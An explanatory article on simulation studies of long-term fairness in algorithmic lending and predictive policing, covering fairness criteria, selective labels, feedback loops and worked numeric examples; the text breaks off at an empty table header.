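# Simulation studies of long-term fairness in algorithmic decisions, and the limits of purely empirical approaches

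## Why fairness has to be followed over time, and how a simulation does it

In machine learning research, long-term fairness means fairness judged over many rounds of decisions, including the effects of those decisions on the population. The usual example is a bank that lends to every applicant whose credit score is above some threshold. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, and the borrower may apply again in either case. After enough rounds, the bank is choosing among people whose scores its own earlier loans have changed. A threshold that suited one group badly at the start can lower that group's scores, and the lower scores then seem to justify lending to the group less. Researchers call this a feedback loop, meaning that decisions change the people or data that later decisions depend on.

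Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* and found that most methods for making algorithms fair measure unfairness at a single moment and assume that the surroundings stay constant. Such a measure is a static fairness criterion, a test of one set of decisions on a fixed population. A bank can pass this test in every round of lending and still do harm over many rounds. To find out when that happens, researchers run computer simulations in which an invented bank lends to an invented population for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

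### Two static criteria

Write A for an applicant's group, Y = 1 for someone who would repay, and Ŷ = 1 for a decision to lend. Demographic parity asks for equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equality of opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who would repay:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Each side of this second equation is a true positive rate, the decision-maker's acceptance rate among people who would succeed. The criterion comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which uses the example that people who pay back their loans should have had an equal chance of getting one. It sets no requirement for people who would default.

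The figures below are invented. They describe a bank that meets one criterion and fails the other.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 40 |
| Accepted | 64 | 34 |
| Accepted and would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Acceptance rate | 64% | 34% |
| True positive rate | 60/80 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |

The bank lends to three quarters of the people in each group who would repay, so equality of opportunity holds exactly, but demographic parity fails by 30 percentage points. To close that gap by lending more to group 2, the bank would have to accept 30 more people there. Only 10 of the people it turned away in that group would repay, so at least 20 of the new loans would go bad. Those defaults would lose the bank money and, where scores respond to defaults, lower the borrowers' scores.

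Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity on two grounds. First, a bank can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen unintentionally when the bank has little data on one group. Second, if repayment rates differ between groups, even a bank with perfect foresight can't satisfy demographic parity while lending to exactly the people who would repay. Equality of opportunity always permits such lending, but checking whether a bank satisfies it requires knowing who would have repaid.

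### What past records leave out

People normally test a lending model by setting aside some past records and comparing the model's error rates on them across groups. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020), a post announcing Google's simulation toolkit of the same name, gives two reasons why this method fails in systems with feedback.

One is that the records are incomplete. In the table above, a real bank would have repayment outcomes for the 98 people it lent to and nothing for the other 102. It could not fill in the row of people who would repay, so it could not calculate the true positive rates. Outcomes that the decision-maker sees only for accepted people are called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not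 a random sample of all cases.

Repayment outcomes can be missing for most of the data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. The company issued 53,367 of those loans, of which 8,644 ended in default. It rejected the other 337,277 applications, so about 86% of the file has no repayment outcome. Even the columns recorded for every application are not fully comparable. The amount recorded for an issued loan may reflect a cut by the credit department, while the amount for a rejected application is what the person requested.

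Testing only on accepted applicants does not solve this problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that studies of credit algorithms have found that such tests systematically misstate both accuracy and fairness for the full pool of applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a gap of zero among accepted people does not guarantee a gap of zero in the population. For equality of opportunity, the test is uninformative. Every good borrower among the accepted applicants has, by definition, been accepted, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups whatever the bank did. Demographic parity does not have this problem because it depends on decisions, not outcomes.

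An obvious repair is to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out what that does to the measured gap. In the simplest case, where the quantity of interest is the difference between the groups in the share of people who would repay,

measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₂e₂)

where r is a group's rejection rate and e is the average amount by which the predictor overstates repayment among that group's rejected applicants. In the table the true gap is 80 − 40 = 40 points. Suppose the predictor is right on average about group 1 and ten points too optimistic about the rejected members of group 2. The bank rejects 66% of group 2, so the measured gap comes out at 40 − 6.6 = 33.4 points, though nobody's ability to repay has changed. An algorithm with orders to shrink the measured gap may end up doing it through the prediction error.

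Retraining can make a model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines missing outcomes with performativity, the effect of deploying a predictive model on the population it predicts. In one of its examples, once a model is deployed, the decision-maker observes only one type of applicant, all of whom succeed. The most extreme model available always fits such data best, so retraining selects it regardless of what the rejected applicants are like.

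Srinivasan's other reason is that a test set is fixed, while repayments and defaults change the scores the bank sees next time. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes credit data sets in general as snapshots taken under one acceptance rule. They contain no repeated dealings between lender and applicants, and no second rule for comparison. However large such a data set is, a bank can't use it to find out how its applicants would have fared after ten years under a lower threshold.

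Lenders could fill this gap by testing rival rules on real applicants, and they can do a little of this. Earlier work that Valdrighi and colleagues cite showed that a decision-maker has to accept some people at random to avoid worsening the bias in its own data. Comparing whole rules over years is harder to justify, because measuring long-run harm to a protected group would require a lender to deploy rules it expects to fail that group. Palit and colleagues argue that this is neither ethically defensible nor compatible with fair-lending regulations. Some field experiments remain possible, but not those that include such rules, which would teach researchers the most about long-run harm.

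### The simulation loop

Google released ML-fairness-gym in February 2020. The toolkit follows the pattern of OpenAI Gym, a framework for training programs by trial and error in simulated worlds. Its main parts are an environment, a decision-maker and a set of metrics. The environment is the simulated population and its dynamics, the rules for how it changes after each decision. The decision-maker, which simulation papers often call the agent, observes people and makes decisions about them using a policy, such as "lend above this score". ML-fairness-gym came with four environments, which simulated lending, college admissions, the allocation of attention (such as where to send a limited number of inspectors) and infectious disease.

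The lending environment has two groups with different starting distributions of credit scores, and an applicant's score sets the probability of repayment. Suppose the environment picks an applicant from group 2 whose score gives a 60% chance of repaying. It draws at random, with those odds, whether this person would repay, and the result is yes. The bank sees the applicant's score and group but not this result. If its threshold for group 2 is a 65% chance of repayment, it rejects the applicant and the score stays the same. If the threshold is 55%, the bank lends and makes a profit, and the environment raises the applicant's score, which raises the group's average. If the applicant had defaulted on the loan, both would have fallen. The environment then picks the next applicant from the updated population.

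In outline, with the toolkit's own name for the main function:

```
run_simulation(env, agent, metrics, num_steps, seed):
    fix the random seed
    repeat num_steps times:
        env picks an applicant from the current population
        env draws would_repay from the applicant's odds    # hidden
        agent decides, from score and group alone
        if the decision is "lend":
            agent learns would_repay, books a gain or a loss
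            env raises the score (repaid) or lowers it (default)
        env adds applicant, would_repay, decision to the history
    compute every metric on the history and return the results
```

The bank in this loop has the same problem of selective labels as a real one, so it needs a way to gather data. In the lending demonstration that goes with *Fairness is not Static* (2020), the paper by Alexander D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues that introduced the toolkit's first results, the bank lends to everyone for the first 200 steps, then uses the outcomes to find the most accurate threshold. Accuracy is a reasonable target only because a bad loan in the demonstration loses exactly as much as a good one earns. Few real banks would lend indiscriminately for 200 rounds, but the example shows that gathering data is part of the policy. Two banks with the same goals can end up with different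 thresholds because one explored more.

ML-fairness-gym's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that metrics can read the environment's hidden state, which the bank cannot see, and so can be used to check whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The person turned down at the 65% threshold is recorded as a good borrower whom the bank missed, which lowers group 2's true positive rate. At any step, a metric can also compute what would have happened under the opposite decision. Valdrighi and colleagues used this kind of access to test their method for coping with selective labels. They compared it with a decision-maker that could see every true outcome and found the two about equally fair. They used semi-synthetic data, meaning real records as a starting population with invented rules for how it changes, and nobody could have run the test on a bank's files. The simulator can supply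 a rejected applicant's outcome because a programmer specified the odds of repayment at every score.

According to the toolkit's *Environments* page, the code only simulates the consequences of decisions, and users judge those consequences by whatever criteria they think important. Users can measure a single run with several metrics. The toolkit has no leaderboards, on the grounds that different notions of fairness are often hard to compare.

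### Yardsticks for a whole run

The most direct way to judge a run is to apply a static fairness criterion in every round. This requires |Δₜ|, the size of the gap between the groups at round t, to stay below some small tolerance for every t. The gap may be in acceptance rates, true positive rates or another measure.

Comparing groups on their totals over all rounds can give a very different answer from comparing them within each round. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank with blue and red applicants. In one round, 1 blue person and 100 red people apply, and the bank rejects them all. In the next, 100 blue people and 1 red person apply, and the bank accepts them all. The two groups have equal acceptance rates in each round, 0% and then 100%, but in total the bank has accepted 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones.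 Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Srinivasan reports the same thing for true positive rates in the lending simulation, where a bank that equalised them at each step did not equalise them over the run.

Xu and colleagues also looked at a common compromise, which is to compute the gap in each round and sum the gaps. Move the one red approval to the earlier round, so that the bank accepts 1 of 100 red applicants and then 0 of 1. The totals have not changed, yet the summed gap jumps from zero to 0.99. A bank that minimises this sum will learn to approve red applicants when hardly any of them are applying. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues define a group's long-term benefit rate as

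total supply over the run / total demand over the run

and take the difference between the highest and lowest group as the bias. For demographic parity, supply is the number of loans approved and demand the number of applicants. For equality of opportunity, supply is the number of good borrowers accepted and demand the number of good borrowers who applied. Both totals can give less weight to later rounds.

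Totals may not always be the better guide. If the blue-and-red bank had no money to lend in the first round, it treated everyone who came that day alike, and the red applicants happened to apply at a bad time. Whether to judge the bank by its rounds or its totals depends on whether one cares about equal treatment on the day or about which group ended up with the loans.

Both of these metrics assess decisions. A third kind assesses outcomes, usually by the gap between the groups' average credit scores or average wealth at the end of the simulation. Giving a group more loans does not necessarily narrow that gap. In the Google simulation, a bank that followed equality of opportunity gave the worse-off group more loans than a profit-maximising bank did, but also left it further behind in credit score. Whether the policy helped that group therefore depends on whether one looks at loans or credit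 scores.

Finally, decisions can affect who still takes part. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) model people who stay or leave according to how the system treats them, and track the ratio between the groups' shares of the population. A group can shrink, and in the extreme vanish, under rules that satisfy a fairness criterion in every round, if what the criterion equalises is not what makes people stay. Measuring only acceptance rates among those who still apply would not reveal this decline.

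Several of these measures gave conflicting results in one lending simulation by Palit and colleagues. They trained a bank to equalise true positive rates between men and women, which brought the gap in approval rates down to 0.01. But the final wealth gap was about 1,087, compared with about 1,181 for a bank with no fairness aim, a difference well within the spread between repeated runs. Women had also gradually stopped applying.

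People can also disagree about whether a policy is fair because they look at different points in time. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) started from real credit-score distributions and computed lending policies that aim for a fair end state. The two groups' chances of getting a loan ended up close together, but they were far apart for the first 20 steps. People who apply during those steps benefit from the end state only if they are still around when it is reached.

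Gohar and colleagues catalogue other notions of long-term fairness. Some compare how much effort rejected people in each group would need to be accepted, and others compare the total long-run reward each group can expect. Gohar and colleagues also identify the tension between fairness at each step and fairness over the whole run as an open problem. Calling a policy "fair in the long run" therefore means little without specifying the fairness measure and the length of the run.

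### Why simulate at all, and what "purely empirical" means

A mathematician would prefer a closed-form solution, a formula that gives the state of the population after any number of rounds directly from the starting scores and the bank's rule. Such a formula would show which groups gain and under what conditions. The toolkit uses simulation instead because simulation has worked in other fields for dynamic systems where, in Srinivasan's words, "closed form analysis is difficult".

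Lending is such a system. The bank's threshold in round 300 depends on the repayments it has observed so far, which depend on chance and on whom it accepted under earlier thresholds. Every loan also shifts the scores. One round of feedback with a simple rule can be worked out by hand, but when the bank learns over thousands of rounds, it is much quicker to run a simulation.

Relying on simulation limits the kind of knowledge a study can produce. A result is purely empirical, as the term is used here, when it rests on the outcomes of runs without a theory of when those outcomes hold. The runs may or may not use real data, since "empirical" refers to the method of finding out by trying. *FairSense* (2025), a later simulation tool for the same kind of question, describes its output as "what-if" analysis. Such an analysis shows what gap a policy leads to if the population starts in a given state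 and responds to loans in a given way. The toolkit's FAQ recommends publishing the settings and the random seed along with the results, so that anyone can reproduce a run exactly. But it also warns that a policy that does well under some settings and starting conditions may play out very differently under others.

In their work on groups that leave, Zhang and colleagues proved that once a group's share starts to shrink it keeps shrinking, provided that a larger share always brings a group better treatment and so a higher rate of staying. A reader who doubts that the result applies to a particular lender can check whether that condition holds. A simulation that ended with the same shrinking group would also depend on conditions, but they would be spread over the starting scores, the repayment odds, the size of each score change and the bank's learning rule, and a single run does not show which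 of them mattered.

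## Lending: how loans change credit scores

Google's lending environment takes its rules from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), in which Liu, Dean and colleagues worked out the effects of one round of lending by hand. They asked whether a fairness criterion raises or lowers the average credit score of the group it is meant to protect. In both their model and Google's environment, a person's score can change only if the bank gives them a loan.

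The model simplifies by assuming that a rejected applicant's score doesn't change. In reality a refused application can lower a score, though Liu and colleagues note that the effect is small compared with that of a default. In the model, wrongly refusing a group's good borrowers doesn't lower the group's scores, so these refusals leave the group behind only because other people's scores rise.

### Two break-even points

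Let p be an applicant's chance of repaying. If repayment adds 75 points to the score and default takes away 150, the figures Liu and colleagues used, then a loan changes the applicant's score on average by

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is zero when p = 150/225 = 2/3. The bank's side has the same form. If a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 4, the expected profit is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

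which is zero when p = 4/5. In general, the break-even chance is the size of the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

Someone with a 90% chance of repaying can therefore expect to gain 52.5 points, and the bank can expect to earn 0.5 units. At 75%, the applicant still gains 18.75 points on average, but the bank loses 0.25 units. At 60%, the applicant loses 15 points on average and the bank loses one unit. A profit-seeking bank refuses applicants whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and four fifths, even though a loan would help them on average. Fairness rules can do some good for this group. Below two thirds, more lending lowers scores on average, whatever the motive for it.

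These figures have become fairly standard. WhyNot's *Delayed Impact*, the documentation for an open-source simulator of the model, lists the 150-point drop and the fourfold loss as default settings. In the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, applicants have scores from 1 to 10, and each loan costs the bank 0.8. If a repaid loan returns 1, this bank also breaks even at an 80% repayment rate.

Liu and colleagues assume throughout that every loan with a positive expected profit also has a positive expected effect on the borrower's score. They reason that banks are cautious because a bank loses the sum it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when the borrower repays. From this assumption they prove that a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score.

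The proof depends on that assumption. The bank in Google's lending demonstration gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default, so it breaks even on borrowers with a 50% chance of repaying. If repaying raised a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150, the bank would profit from lending to people with a 60% chance of repaying, but their scores would fall on average. A lender that charges very high interest or can seize collateral might be in that position.

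### From one borrower to a group

People in a group differ in their chances of repaying, so a bank that lends to more of them has to include people with lower chances. Group A, the invented group below, has 100 members, 20 at each of five chances of repaying. Profit is in units of what the bank earns on one repaid loan.

| Lowest chance of repaying that the bank accepts | Share of group A with a loan | Average score change of the last 20 borrowers added | Change in group A's average score | Bank's profit |
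|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | +52.5 | +10.5 | +10 |
| 75% | 40% | +18.75 | +14.25 | +5 |
| 60% | 60% | −15 | +11.25 | −15 |
| 50% | 80% | −37.5 | +3.75 | −45 |
| 40% | 100% | −60 | −8.25 | −85 |

A profit-maximising bank lends to 20% of the group. Lending to 40% raises the group's average gain in credit score from 10.5 points to its peak of 14.25. At 60%, the bank is lending to some people whose scores a loan lowers on average, but the group's average gain is still larger than under the profit-maximising bank. Past about 62%, the average gain is smaller than under that bank but still positive, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Past about 86%, the group's average score falls, which they call active harm.

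"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" calls the graph of average score change against the share of people with loans the outcome curve. It proves that the curve is always humped as long as a higher score means a better expected result from a loan. The bank lends to the safest applicants first, so each further loan does less good than the one before it. A fairness criterion's effect on average scores therefore depends on the share of people it leads the bank to lend to.

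The bank could also aim directly for the top of the curve. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score gain subject to a limit on lost profit. In the table, a bank willing to give up 5 units of profit would lend to 40% of group A. They had thus already proposed targeting outcomes before Palit and colleagues, who say that a rule targeting equal outcomes in their own simulator refutes the delayed-impact result. To target outcomes, the bank must know how loans change scores, which it doesn't need to know to equalise acceptance rates.

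### Why a small group is at greater risk

Suppose the other group, B, is much better off. Of every 100 members, 88 have a 90% chance of repaying and 12 have a 75% chance. A bank that seeks only to maximize profit lends to 88% of group B and 20% of group A. Under demographic parity, it must use the same acceptance rate for both groups.

If the groups are the same size, the bank settles on a common lending rate of 40%. A higher rate would mean lending to people in group A with a 60% chance of repaying. The bank would lose 1 unit on each of these loans and gain only 0.5 from the matching extra loan to group B. If group A makes up 18% of the population, every 18 extra loans to group A come with 82 to group B, so the bank loses 18 units but gains 41. It therefore keeps raising the common rate to 88%, where group B has no safe borrowers left. By then, it is lending to people in group A who have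 a 40% chance of repaying.

| Rule | Group A's share of the population | Loans to A | Loans to B | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | any | 20% | 88% | +10.5 |
| Demographic parity | 50% | 40% | 40% | +14.25 |
| Equality of opportunity | 50% | 40% | 51% | +14.25 |
| Demographic parity | 18% | 88% | 88% | −1.05 |
| Equality of opportunity | 18% | 80% | 86% | +3.75 |

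The same criterion thus gives group A either the best or the worst result in the table, depending only on the group's size. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to the disadvantaged group at the other group's profit-maximising rate would lower the disadvantaged group's average score, then demographic parity does active harm whenever that group is a small enough part of the population.

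Equality of opportunity is milder in this example because the bank has to lend to the same share of good borrowers in each group, and most of group A's good borrowers have scores near the top of their group. But Liu and colleagues also found populations in which demographic parity harms the group and equality of opportunity helps it, and others in which the reverse happens, so they conclude that no general rule can rank the two.

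Equality of opportunity can even reduce lending to the group it is meant to protect. For example, a very unequal group of 100 people might have 30 with a 95% chance of repaying and 70 with a 10% chance. A profit-maximising bank lends to the 30, who include about 80% of the group's good borrowers. If the other group has 60 people at 85% and 40 at 75%, the bank lends to the 60, who include only 63% of that group's good borrowers. The unequal group then has the higher true positive rate, although it gets half as many loans. If it is again 18% of the population, the cheapest way to equalise the rates is to cut its loans from 30 to about 24.

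The examples so far assume that the bank knows everyone's chance of repaying. If the bank instead underestimates one group, for example by estimating a 75% chance for people whose true chance is 85%, it refuses loans that would have helped both the bank and the borrowers. A criterion that pushes it to lend more can then increase lending by more before it does harm. Liu and colleagues prove that such underestimates widen the range of cases in which fairness criteria help, so whether a criterion is a good idea depends partly on how badly the bank currently misjudges the group.

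A profit-maximising bank can widen the gap between two groups even when it lowers neither group's average score. In the example, it adds 10.5 points to group A's average and 46.2 to group B's, so the gap grows by almost 36 points. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), which models a population's propensity to repay as a continuous distribution, shows that lenders who maximise returns separately for each group can produce a "Matthew effect", in which those who are ahead pull further ahead. This is compatible with the theorem of Liu and colleagues, which concerns whether a group's average rises or falls, not the gap between groups.

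The gap is a misleading measure for another reason. With equal-sized groups, demographic parity reduces the gap's growth by about 29 points. Only about 4 of those points come from group A gaining more, while the other 25 come from group B getting fewer than half the loans it had before.

### The same model with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues then replaced invented groups with a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They compared black and non-Hispanic white borrowers, and set the groups' shares of the population at 18% and 82%. They took the spread of scores in each group and the chance of repaying at each score from the data, but chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points and the bank's profits and losses themselves.

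When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score. Equality of opportunity changed that average by about as much as profit maximisation did, and neither lowered it. When the loss was ten times the profit, no rule lowered the group's average. At that ratio, a bank needs a repayment chance of 10/11, or about 91%, before it will lend, so it lends less to everybody. An equal acceptance rate across groups then no longer requires it to accept black applicants with scores as low.

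The paper's most quoted finding, that a fairness criterion can hurt the people it should protect, thus holds for one criterion at one of the two loss ratios. The theorems are stronger than the simulations because they state what has to be true for the harm to occur. The simulations on credit scores show that realistic distributions can meet those conditions, provided that loans change scores roughly as assumed. Even the repayment data fit the model loosely, because a default meant falling at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months, rather than failing to repay one particular loan.

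Hardt and colleagues had prepared the data for an earlier study, in which they calculated how much profit the bank would lose under each criterion. They assumed that the bank breaks even on a loan with an 82% chance of repayment, which means that a default loses about 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns. Equality of opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, demographic parity 69.8%, and a single threshold for everyone 99.3%. A loan with less than a two-thirds chance of repayment lowers the borrower's expected score, and it also loses money on average for a bank that needs a chance of 80% or more to break even.

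Both studies let the bank set a different threshold for each racial group, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may face legal challenges. In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Meursault and co-authors studied separate thresholds for low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods and for all others. Separate thresholds reduced disparities, but the lender also accepted more people who went on to default, which could hurt both those borrowers and the lender. The trade-off improved when the lender also adopted a more sophisticated prediction model. This fits the arithmetic above, since a lender that predicts default more accurately makes fewer bad loans while reaching the same share of good borrowers.

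### Many rounds of lending

Liu and colleagues deliberately modeled only one round of lending. They argue that the designer of a lending system usually knows when it will next be reviewed, and that over longer periods changes in the wider economy might matter more than the bank's choices. D'Amour and colleagues instead ran the model for many steps in Google's toolkit.

To see what repetition can do, suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next one by 5 percentage points, and that defaulting lowers it by 10. The gain and the loss stand in the same ratio as 75 and 150, so the break-even chance is still two thirds. If the bank lends to the same people in every round, their average chance of repaying after t rounds is

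pₜ = 2/3 + 1.15ᵗ × (p₀ − 2/3)

where p₀ is the chance they all started with. (The formula holds only until somebody reaches 0% or 100%.) The distance from two thirds grows by 15% per round. After five rounds, people who started at 75% average 83.4%, and people who started at 60% average 53.3%. They were 15 points apart at the beginning and are now 30 points apart, though the bank has treated them identically.

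A threshold interrupts this process but does not help people whose scores have already fallen. Suppose the bank's threshold is 55%. A borrower who starts at 60% and defaults drops to 50%, and the bank refuses any further loan. Because rejection leaves the score unchanged, that person stays at 50% for the rest of the simulation. A bank with a threshold of 65% would never have lent to this borrower, who would still be at 60%. In this model, lowering the threshold gives more people a first loan, but it also means that more people default and cannot recover their scores.

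The researchers measured each group's credit as its probability of repayment. Their equal-opportunity bank, which maximised profit subject to equal opportunity, gave the disadvantaged group more loans than the profit-maximising bank did but left it further behind in credit. Srinivasan traces both results to the lower threshold that the equal-opportunity bank sometimes set for that group.

Liu and colleagues prove that equality of opportunity can lead to overlending in some populations, but in their runs on real credit scores it did not cause active harm at either loss ratio. Srinivasan presents the overlending in the Google result as something they had already found, which is true only of their theorems. The Google result is better read as one case in which the possible harm occurs, given one set of starting scores and stakes.

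*FairSense* provides some support, using a different simulation on the same credit data. Its sensitivity analysis varied the simulation's settings and found that choosing the profit-maximising bank reduced long-term unfairness the most, and that how much the bank gains or loses on its loans also mattered. This support is only partly independent, because both simulations are based on the same model of lending. If rejected applicants in reality end up worse off because they cannot borrow, both simulations omit a harm that falls most heavily on people the profit-maximising bank refuses.

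### Loans or credit scores

Srinivasan leaves open whether loans or credit scores are the better measure of the disadvantaged group's welfare.

One argument for counting loans is that people borrow money to use it. A family that buys a house and repays the mortgage gains far more than 75 points on a credit score. An average score also doesn't show how many people gained. If ten borrowers each have a 60% chance of repaying, about six will repay and gain 75 points each, while about four will default and lose 150 each. The average falls by about 15 points, although most of the borrowers are better off. Liu and colleagues themselves list individual outcomes and measures other than the average as topics for further work.

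But a loan also puts the borrower in debt. Public Citizen's *Fostering equality in borrowing* gives the abstract of an article by the law professor Abbye Atkinson, who argues that the US Congress has spent fifty years promoting borrowing as a route to equality without properly accounting for what debt does to people. Counting loans as a benefit repeats this mistake on a smaller scale, because a loan that ends in default counts as much as one that the borrower repays.

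Real figures have the same ambiguity. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports that Black Americans born between 1978 and 1985 had on average $32,720 of mortgage debt in 2020, compared with $100,900 for White Americans of the same age. The averages were $6,657 and $8,804 for car loans, and $2,787 and $5,078 for credit cards. Each difference could reflect less access to credit or a lighter burden of debt. The mortgage figures look more like a lack of access, since a mortgage usually comes with a house. Credit scores are also lower for Black Americans. Those whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income have scores of around 660, about the same as White Americans whose parents were at the 25th.

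The credit score has a further weakness as a measure of welfare. In the model, a lower score means a lower chance of repaying the next loan, so a default does lasting damage. A real score is partly a lender's estimate, so it may fall after a default because the borrower's circumstances have worsened or because the lender has learned how bad they already were. The loan has done harm only in the first case, although a lower score makes later borrowing harder in both.

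Neither measure is enough alone, but the break-even calculation can combine them. If what a borrower does with a repaid loan is worth another 25 points of credit score, repayment is worth 100 points, and the break-even chance of repayment falls from 67% to 150/250, or 60%. If instead a default does the borrower further harm equivalent to 75 points, perhaps through a repossessed car, the break-even chance rises to 225/300, or 75%. A borrower with a 65% chance of repaying should get the loan under the first valuation but not the second. Choosing between the valuations requires knowledge about borrowers' lives, which more simulation runs cannot provide.

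### Equal rates every year, unequal rates overall

The invented figures below show how the equal-opportunity bank in the Google simulation could equalise true positive rates at every step but not over the whole run. A "creditworthy" applicant is one who would repay.

| | Group 1: creditworthy applicants | Group 1: accepted | Group 2: creditworthy applicants | Group 2: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
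| Year 1 (rate 50%) | 100 | 50 | 300 | 150 |
| Year 2 (rate 80%) | 300 | 240 | 100 | 80 |
| Both years | 400 | 290 | 400 | 230 |
| Overall rate | | 72.5% | | 57.5% |

In each year the bank accepts the same share of creditworthy applicants from both groups, but over the two years combined it accepts 72.5% of group 1's and 57.5% of group 2's. This is another case of Simpson's paradox, this time in the true positive rate. It happens because most of group 2's creditworthy applicants applied in the year when the bank was strict, while most of group 1's applied in the year when it was generous.

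With two years and a common rate in each, the size of the overall gap is easy to write down:

overall gap = (rate in year 2 − rate in year 1) × (s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each group's creditworthy applicants who applied in year 2. Here that is (80% − 50%) × (75% − 25%) = 15 percentage points. The gap disappears if the bank is equally strict in both years, or if both groups' good borrowers are spread over the years in the same way.

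In a lending simulation with feedback, neither condition is likely to hold. The bank revises its thresholds as it learns, so its strictness changes. Its loans also change how many people in each group are creditworthy. If group 2's scores fall over the run, its creditworthy applicants are concentrated in the early rounds, as in the table. A bank that becomes more generous over time will then favour group 1 overall, and one that becomes stricter will favour group 2.

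Correcting the totals afterwards is awkward. In year 2, the bank in the table could accept all 100 of group 2's creditworthy applicants, bringing that group's overall rate to 62.5%. To match this, it would have to accept only 200 of group 1's 300, or 67%, instead of 80%. Forty creditworthy applicants in group 1 would be denied loans because of whom the bank rejected a year earlier, and the 150 creditworthy people it rejected from group 2 that year would not benefit unless they applied again. Srinivasan concludes that equality of opportunity is difficult to interpret when the population is changing. Without the correction, an auditor would find no violation in either year alone, but a gap of 15 points when pooling both.

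## Policing and inspection: how decisions determine what is recorded

A bank's loans change its borrowers' credit scores, but a police patrol may change a district's crime statistics without changing the amount of crime, because officers record only the incidents they come across. If commanders plan the next patrols from those records, they send officers back to where they have already been. The same can happen at any agency that has too few inspectors and sends them where they found problems before. This is a more severe version of the selective labels problem, because a bank knows which applicants it rejected, while a police force has no list of the crimes it missed.

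### Oakland's drug records

To find out how far police records depart from actual crime, researchers need a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a grid covering Oakland, California. They did this by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly uniform across the city, but two areas with largely non-white and low-income residents, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as places outside them.

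Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm estimates a background rate of crime for each place and temporarily raises the forecast there after each recorded incident, a method borrowed from earthquake science, where it is used to model aftershocks. For each day of 2011, Lum and Isaac identified the squares with the highest forecasts, which would have received extra patrols. Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races.

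That exercise has no feedback because the extra patrols find no additional crime. In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the observed crimes in every targeted square and included the additions in the data for later days. The gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and those for the rest of the city then kept growing. The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in Oakland.

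Lum answered several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). One was that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at places such as parties and nightclubs. This only partly meets the objection, since a nightclub may be far from a user's home. Lum's better reply is that even if the records started out as a representative sample of crime, extra discoveries in targeted places would make them unrepresentative. Critics also said that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime, but Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites emails in which the company's lobbyist told the San Francisco police that it does.

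### Two districts and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues showed that the loop can start without biased records. Their model has one officer, two districts and an urn of balls. Each red ball represents a recorded incident in district A, and each black ball represents one in district B. Every day, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

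The share of red balls is thus both the record of past crime in A and the chance that the officer goes to A tomorrow. The model is generous to the police, because the officer finds crime at exactly the true rate in each district, λ_A or λ_B. Ensign and colleagues want each district to receive the same share of patrols as it has of crime. With n_A red and n_B black balls in the urn, the chance that the next new ball is red is

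n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

For the urn's proportions to reflect the relative crime rates, this chance would have to be λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). The extra factors n_A and n_B create the feedback loop because they make a new record more likely in a district that already has more records.

One of their examples has crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B. The table below applies those rates to an invented police force that makes 1,000 patrols a month and starts with 50 incidents on record in each district. The figures are averages, so some incident counts are not whole numbers.

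| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B | B's share of all records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
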